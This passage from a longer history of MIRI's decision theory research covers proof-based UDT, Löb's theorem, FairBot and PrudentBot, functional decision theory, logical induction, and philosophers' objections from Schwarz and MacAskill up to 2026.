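So if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, then the agent takes the 5. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, if PA proves that a statement is true whenever it is provable in PA, then PA also proves the statement itself. If PA can establish the reasoning in the previous paragraph, it therefore proves that the agent takes the 5, and the agent does.

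PA can establish it only with detailed knowledge of the order in which the agent searches for proofs. Benson-Tilsen studies simple agents that know their own search order. He proves that their choices depend only on the true outcome of each action and the first outcome they check for it. For example, an agent that first checks whether the better action yields 0, and whether the worse one yields 5, will take the worse action. Only a search that begins with the highest possible outcome for every action guarantees the best result.

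With that order, a proof that the agent won't take an action also yields a proof that the action leads to the best possible outcome, which gives the agent a reason to take it. Vladimir Nesov had suggested a rule with a similar effect, called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. As long as PA proves only true statements, the agent never finds such a proof.

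Soares and Fallenstein's procedure works for an agent that uses it to evaluate itself, because it checks the best outcome for every policy before it considers any other outcome. "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" overstates the reason by claiming that PA can't prove of any policy that the agent won't choose it. In Retro Blackmail, if the procedure considers Refuse first, it finds its proof, and PA can then prove that the agent refuses and so does not pay. The conference paper argues more carefully that either the agent returns an action that really leads to the best outcome on the list, or there is no action that PA can prove it won't take. In the second case, every proof the procedure finds is genuine.

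Benson-Tilsen considers playing chicken unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

In an online discussion of Soares and Fallenstein's report, a reader suggested a simpler repair, which was to add "A() outputs x" to PA as an axiom and see what utility followed. This changes nothing, since proving a utility from the added axiom is equivalent to proving in PA that if A() outputs x, that utility follows. For an action that the agent provably won't take, the enlarged system is inconsistent and proves everything. The reader then suggested checking for inconsistency first and ignoring any action that caused it. The reply was that this leads to spurious proofs of inconsistency. If PA can prove what the agent will do, only one action is consistent with PA, and which one it is depends on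 the proofs that the checker finds first. An agent that discards an action because PA proves it won't take that action makes the proof correct, whereas an agent that plays chicken would take the action and make the proof wrong, so PA can't contain such a proof about it.

### What proof search leaves out

Proof-based UDT needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a program will ever stop, because otherwise the agent could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Soares and Fallenstein accept this in a definition of the best choice, since nobody has to run a definition. They are more concerned about environments that involve chance, because if a policy's outcome depends on a coin toss, there is no proof that the policy leads to any particular outcome.

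The natural remedy is to compute expected utility conditional on the statement that A() outputs a given policy. According to Benson-Tilsen, this was Dai's original formulation. But an agent that can work out its own output will assign zero probability to every policy except one, which was among the first objections to EDT. Playing chicken doesn't carry over easily either. The agent could immediately take any action it assigned zero probability, but Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this might only make the action's probability infinitesimal.

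PA may also be too weak to supply the proofs, particularly if other agents are themselves searching for proofs about what UDT will do. Even when the agent finds every proof it needs, it does badly in some games. In one that Slepnev devised in 2011, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the person perfectly, and the person, who can't simulate the agent, has heard that it is a very good predictor. The person therefore writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and settle for 1, which it does.

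The agent can't earn more than $1 against a 9, but the person wrote 9 only because the agent would respond by taking the $1. If the agent were known to write 5 whatever it predicted, a sensible person would write 5 too. As in the blackmail cases, the agent would do better by not adapting to what it learns. Policy selection doesn't help here because it only stops the agent from adapting to its *observations*. The agent works out the person's number by computation, and proof-based UDT takes into account everything that PA can prove.

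### Programs that read each other's code

Proof search had more success in a narrower problem, where two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. Earlier researchers had written a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects even against programs that differ from it trivially. Programs that simulate each other also fail, because the simulations never end. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead has programs search for proofs about each other. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky were among the co-authors, and the work began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

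Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. When two FairBots meet, it seems that they might equally well both cooperate or both defect, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Slepnev had shown that they cooperate:

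- Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.
- By the design of the programs, if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true.
- So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
- PA can prove the previous line, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Löb's theorem leads both programs to the better result here, unlike in the choice between 5 and 10, where it leads the agent to the worse action. This is because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so the self-confirming statement is that both programs cooperate.

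FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone and that FairBot could safely exploit. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting such a program with a deliberately silly example, in which someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something much worse, but it almost certainly won't, and nobody thinks the person is obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

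Their second program, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The stronger system is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to predict FairBot, which defects against DefectBot only because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. It needs the second condition to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, because both provably cooperate with it.

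These results bear on the first gap in the graphical version of UDT. Two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different languages, and neither has to recognize the other as a copy. But FairBot doesn't compare what would happen if it cooperated with what would happen if it defected. Its programmers gave it a rule for this particular game, so it doesn't provide the general account of logical counterfactuals that Soares and Fallenstein needed. Barasz and colleagues also answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because real agents can't exchange source code with perfect reliability and the computations may be impossibly long.

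They also found obstacles to calling any such program the best. If two programs of this type behave differently against at least one other program of the type, then some third program cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse. Opponents of this type respond only to what a program does, not to how its code is written, so one can't dismiss them as arbitrarily punishing a particular theory. In this one setting, the result supports Greene's suspicion that no decision theory does best across all fair tests.

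Later researchers kept using these programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the approach to agents with limited computing power. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to derive cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein say that UDT systematically outperforms CDT. They base this on a broader comparison of decision theories, Daniel Hintze's *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), from Arizona State University's honors college. Slepnev's number game is not a counterexample, because a CDT agent that could simulate the person would also write 1. The causal theorist's distinction between rational acts and good agents also applies to Hintze's result.

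### If the problem is too hard

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that there may be no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, or that people may build smarter-than-human systems before anyone finds one. Their fallback is an indirect approach from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The system would look for the decision theory that people would have wanted with more time to think, instead of relying on its own judgment. This is meant to avoid the problem that an agent left to improve itself does so by the standards of the optimization target it started with.

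The system would still need an initial decision theory, and its developers would have to trust it to handle this first task well. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that the decision theory of the time was good enough even for that. If the developers settled for CDT, they would still have to work out how to draw its causal graph and what counts as an observation. The fallback would change which questions in decision theory were most urgent, but researchers would still have to answer some of them before building the system.

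## 2016 to 2026: reviews, philosophers' objections and later work

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, made the first large outside assessment of MIRI's research. Four of its technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had recently taken up risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $500,000 to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about its technical work. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

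Open Philanthropy's review covered five results that MIRI submitted from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a system can reason about systems like itself. "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" was not among them, so the review assesses the research programme but not the arguments about EDT and CDT. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks compared with other research. It compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

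In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), some reviewers admired work they thought irrelevant. One paper presented a theorem prover that could reason about its own proofs, and an outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. An internal reviewer found the paper impressive but expected real AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics rather than by proving theorems. The same doubt applies to proof-based UDT. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate something that wouldn't work.

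Soares also wrote that the 2015 version of the decision theory report had helped answer the question of whether one simple, principled rule could do better than CDT in Newcomb's problem and better than EDT in medical cases like the chewing gum problem. The rule does better in both, but only because the right graph is already clear in such textbook problems.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours on the agenda for Open Philanthropy, estimated a chance of about 10% that a mature version of this "highly reliable agent design" research would significantly help people build aligned AI. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Yet he was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy. He based this mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers, and attributed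 the lack of wider support to social dynamics and poor communication. Soares replied with an analogy from programming. In the early 1970s, C's designers chose to mark the end of a string with a special character instead of storing its length, and that small decision still causes security flaws.

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI moved policy and public communication above research in its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

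### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recasts the ideas of the 2014 report for philosophers. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior "subjunctively depends" on it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither causes the other's answer. If both are pink, their colors have no such connection. Yudkowsky and Soares think a choice and a good prediction of it are connected like the calculators' answers, while a habit and a disease caused by the same gene are more like the calculators' colors.

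In their notation, V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is its beliefs and G is a graph of what depends on what. CDT chooses the action a that maximizes

E(V | do(Act = a), x)

and FDT chooses the a that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

FDT therefore varies the output of an algorithm, as UDT does. CDT treats the observation x as a fact about the world the agent is in, while FDT uses x only to determine which output to vary, so an agent holding a blackmail letter still considers a world where it never received one. For simplicity, the main text has FDT choose single actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects policies, a difference they think matters only when several agents are involved.

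They also have a new argument against CDT. Death has perfectly predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting there. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to you. For $1 you can buy a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give you a 50% chance of escape. A causal agent treats Death's location as fixed. It calculates that it has at least a 50% chance of survival if it goes to the city where Death is less likely to be, so it won't pay for the coin. But it also knows that Death will find it wherever it chooses to go. An FDT agent buys the coin. This case is harder to dismiss as a reward for irrationality, because the causal agent turns down a chance of survival that it believes the coin would give it.

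The largest gap in the 2014 report remained. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator called "true", which would revise the agent's beliefs to suppose that a mathematical statement holds. They acknowledge that it isn't clear how to define this operator, and instead require someone to supply a graph of dependencies, G. They call working out these dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Pearl had described how to do this for causes, but nobody had done it for mathematical facts.

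Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems, but they define "fair" only informally: a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may not. This seems unfair, but it fits the informal definition because the punishment depends only on the action. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the FDT agent's result with how the CDT agent would do if the copy were of the CDT agent instead, but they have no general rule for translating problems in this way.

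### Probabilities for mathematical facts

In September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method that seemed to supply one of the missing pieces. Ordinary probability theory requires certainty about everything that follows from what one knows, so it doesn't allow for doubt about the result of a long calculation. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it proves more. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The method guarantees that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, given enough digits of π, a logical inductor should assign the same probability to a distant digit being 5 as to its being 3, even before anyone can compute that digit.

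Logical induction gives an agent reasonable uncertainty about what programs will output, including its own, but it does not specify what would happen if a program had a different output. Demski, by then a researcher at MIRI, explained in 2019 that logical induction had so far yielded only a kind of evidential conditional. An agent can estimate how likely an outcome is given that its algorithm outputs a certain action, which matches FDT in some problems but not in general. This method therefore has the same difficulty as EDT with actions that the agent is nearly certain not to take.

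Demski and Garrabrant restated the open problem in "Embedded Agency", a series they began publishing in 2018. They contrast an embedded agent with a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to results. An embedded agent has no such function because it is part of the world it acts on. Their main example is a choice between $5 and $10, which involves the spurious proofs that MIRI had studied in 2014. The series presented the problem alongside others in the agenda, such as how an agent can model a world larger than itself, but did not solve it.

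### A referee's report

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round, and the editors rejected it. He thought it made a significant point and could have become publishable with more work.

His most serious complaint is that FDT has no account of counterpossibles. By the ordinary rule that anything follows from a falsehood, supposing that FDT recommended taking both boxes would imply that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had pointed out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. But nobody knew in 2017 whether it was false, so the example shows only that people can reason under uncertainty, and an agent that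 can prove what it will do isn't uncertain about it.

Schwarz adds that the supposition would make the agent's beliefs violate the laws of probability, because the agent presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. This undermines the paper's claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Logical induction relaxes the laws of probability in a principled way, but Joyce's theorem assumes them. Schwarz also asks whether FDT, if it gave a different answer in one problem, would keep its actual answers in others. If it would not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

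Logicians are still working on such suppositions. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) cites Daniel Nolan's work on impossible worlds and the debate over whether every counterpossible is trivially true. A logic that determined which counterpossibles are true would answer part of Schwarz's complaint, but FDT would also need the probability of each outcome under the supposition.

Schwarz also offers a case in which FDT agents seem to live worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A commenter objected that FDT makes it more likely that people like him exist. Schwarz replied that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better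 here. The commenter's point is that FDT brings more agents into existence, which is different from helping an existing agent get what it wants.

Schwarz suggests that someone designing an agent change its values instead of its decision theory. A CDT agent that would rather ruin its blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate. This could work for many realistic cases, but it gives up part of Soares and Fallenstein's goal of finding a good procedure for whatever preferences the agent already has. A vengeful agent would also take revenge when its reputation for vengeance had deterred nobody.

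### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, made the objection about rational acts with a more extreme case. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Taking Left sets off a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion.

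Let D be the dollar value you place on avoiding that death. Before the prediction, the two policies compare as follows:

- Always taking Left costs D / 10²⁴ on average, because you burn only if the predictor makes a mistake.
- Always taking Right costs about $100.

Left is the better policy unless D exceeds 10²⁶ dollars, so FDT recommends it. But you can see the bomb, so you know that taking Left will cost you D and taking Right will cost you $100. MacAskill holds that any plausible decision theory must choose the better outcome when the outcomes are certain, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

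Demski replied that this is like criticizing a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. He thought that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to be in it, and that a theory should be judged by how well its policy does across that whole process. Someone who takes Left almost never sees the bomb. MacAskill had objected that judging by earlier beliefs would lead a person to order an avocado sandwich after discovering that they prefer hummus. Demski answered that the best policy by those earlier beliefs is "choose whichever you turn out to like", so the person orders hummus. This reply succeeds because a policy can respond to new information. In Bomb, though, the best policy is to accept a painful death even after learning of the bomb, and Demski's argument gives someone who cares only about what happens from then on no reason to follow it.

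Dai conceded more, accepting that selfishness poses a real problem for UDT as a theory of human choice. If the simulated person also sees a bomb, someone facing the boxes can't tell whether they are real or simulated. A selfish person might reason that a simulation ends regardless of what it chooses, and that the real person should avoid burning. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". However, Dai saw little reason to build an AI with such values.

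### Which algorithm is a machine running?

MacAskill's other main objection applies even if one accepts FDT's fatal recommendation in Bomb. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two machines compute the same function if a minus sign marks a positive number in that country, but different functions if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill argues that nothing in the machines determines which is true, so nothing determines whether a predictor is running your algorithm. On a permissive account of computation, if some process in the US economy happened to match the structure of your algorithm, FDT would require you to consider how your choice changed the economy.

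Many predictors don't simulate anyone. One might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. MacAskill thinks that under FDT this would be a mere correlation, so the agent would take both boxes, although the case for taking one never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski was sympathetic, but suggested that taking both might be right when the prediction is this crude. He also thought a weak connection between the choice and the prediction might remain. If 10% of Scots had read a fairy tale that influenced their choice, a Scot who chose differently might suppose that those readers would too, but that might not be enough to change the prediction.

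Demski admitted that the calculators pose a big challenge and said that a successful theory must avoid the result about the economy. He pointed to simplified models based on provability in which the theory is well defined. He also argued that CDT has a similar gap, since it too needs someone to supply a graph, and physical facts may ultimately be mathematical ones. Another commenter answered that a physical system already comes with a way to ask causal questions, because one can change its state at a given moment and calculate what follows. There is no comparable way to change the result of a sum. CDT therefore has less left to explain, as Yudkowsky and Soares had accepted when they credited Pearl with an account that they lacked.

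### Meacham's version

The reception of Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory helps show how much of the resistance to FDT comes from its authors' position outside academia. Meacham's theory appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, in the paper on binding that Soares and Fallenstein cite. It recommends that an agent do whatever it would have bound itself to do, given its initial beliefs. It has causal and evidential versions, and the evidential one, like FDT, recommends taking Left in Bomb. It needs no impossible suppositions as long as the agent is uncertain what it will do.

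Philosophers seem to have discussed it very little. Meacham used it mainly to rebut the claim that every decision rule brings disaster to agents who can't bind themselves, and considered it as a theory in its own right only in a footnote. FDT provoked far more argument without first appearing in a journal. Levinstein and Soares published a defense of FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, but it persuaded few philosophers. This makes Dewey's explanation from social dynamics less convincing. Many philosophers reject the idea that a plan's earlier advantages can justify an act that is now plainly worse.

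### Decision theory or commitment theory

The dispute resumed on LessWrong in mid-2026. One critic argued that FDT turns into EDT under the obvious repair, which is to ask what you would expect if you *learned* that your algorithm had a certain output. Suppose a predictor looks only for a gene that is common among people who take both boxes. Learning that your algorithm takes one box is evidence that you lack the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box, even though FDT was supposed to ignore such correlations.

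A commenter proposed using proof to separate the two. If twins' programs are written in languages that differ only in swapping upper- and lower-case letters, one can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, so if one twin cooperates, the other does too. No such proof connects an algorithm to a gene. This approach handles the case of the calculators when a translation is available, much as FairBot cooperates with programs it doesn't recognize. It doesn't help with a predictor who uses a rough model and is right 90% of the time.

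In July 2026 another writer proposed treating FDT as a theory of commitment rather than a rival account of rational choice. Almost everyone agrees that it is worth binding oneself in advance to refuse blackmail. One could therefore make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who had made it would take Left in Bomb to keep that commitment, without having to claim that the choice affects the past. The proposal resolves much of the disagreement with Schwarz and MacAskill, who both accept that it can be good to be the sort of agent that refuses. It does not solve the problem of counterfactuals, since one still has to work out what a commitment implies for agents who are similar but not identical.

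The proposal also works less well for AI than for people. Its author notes that hardly anyone has been predicting a person's choices in enough detail for a late commitment to matter. In Retro Blackmail, an AI's commitment would come too late. The AI would have to act as though it had made the commitment from the start, and causal decision theory gives it no reason to.
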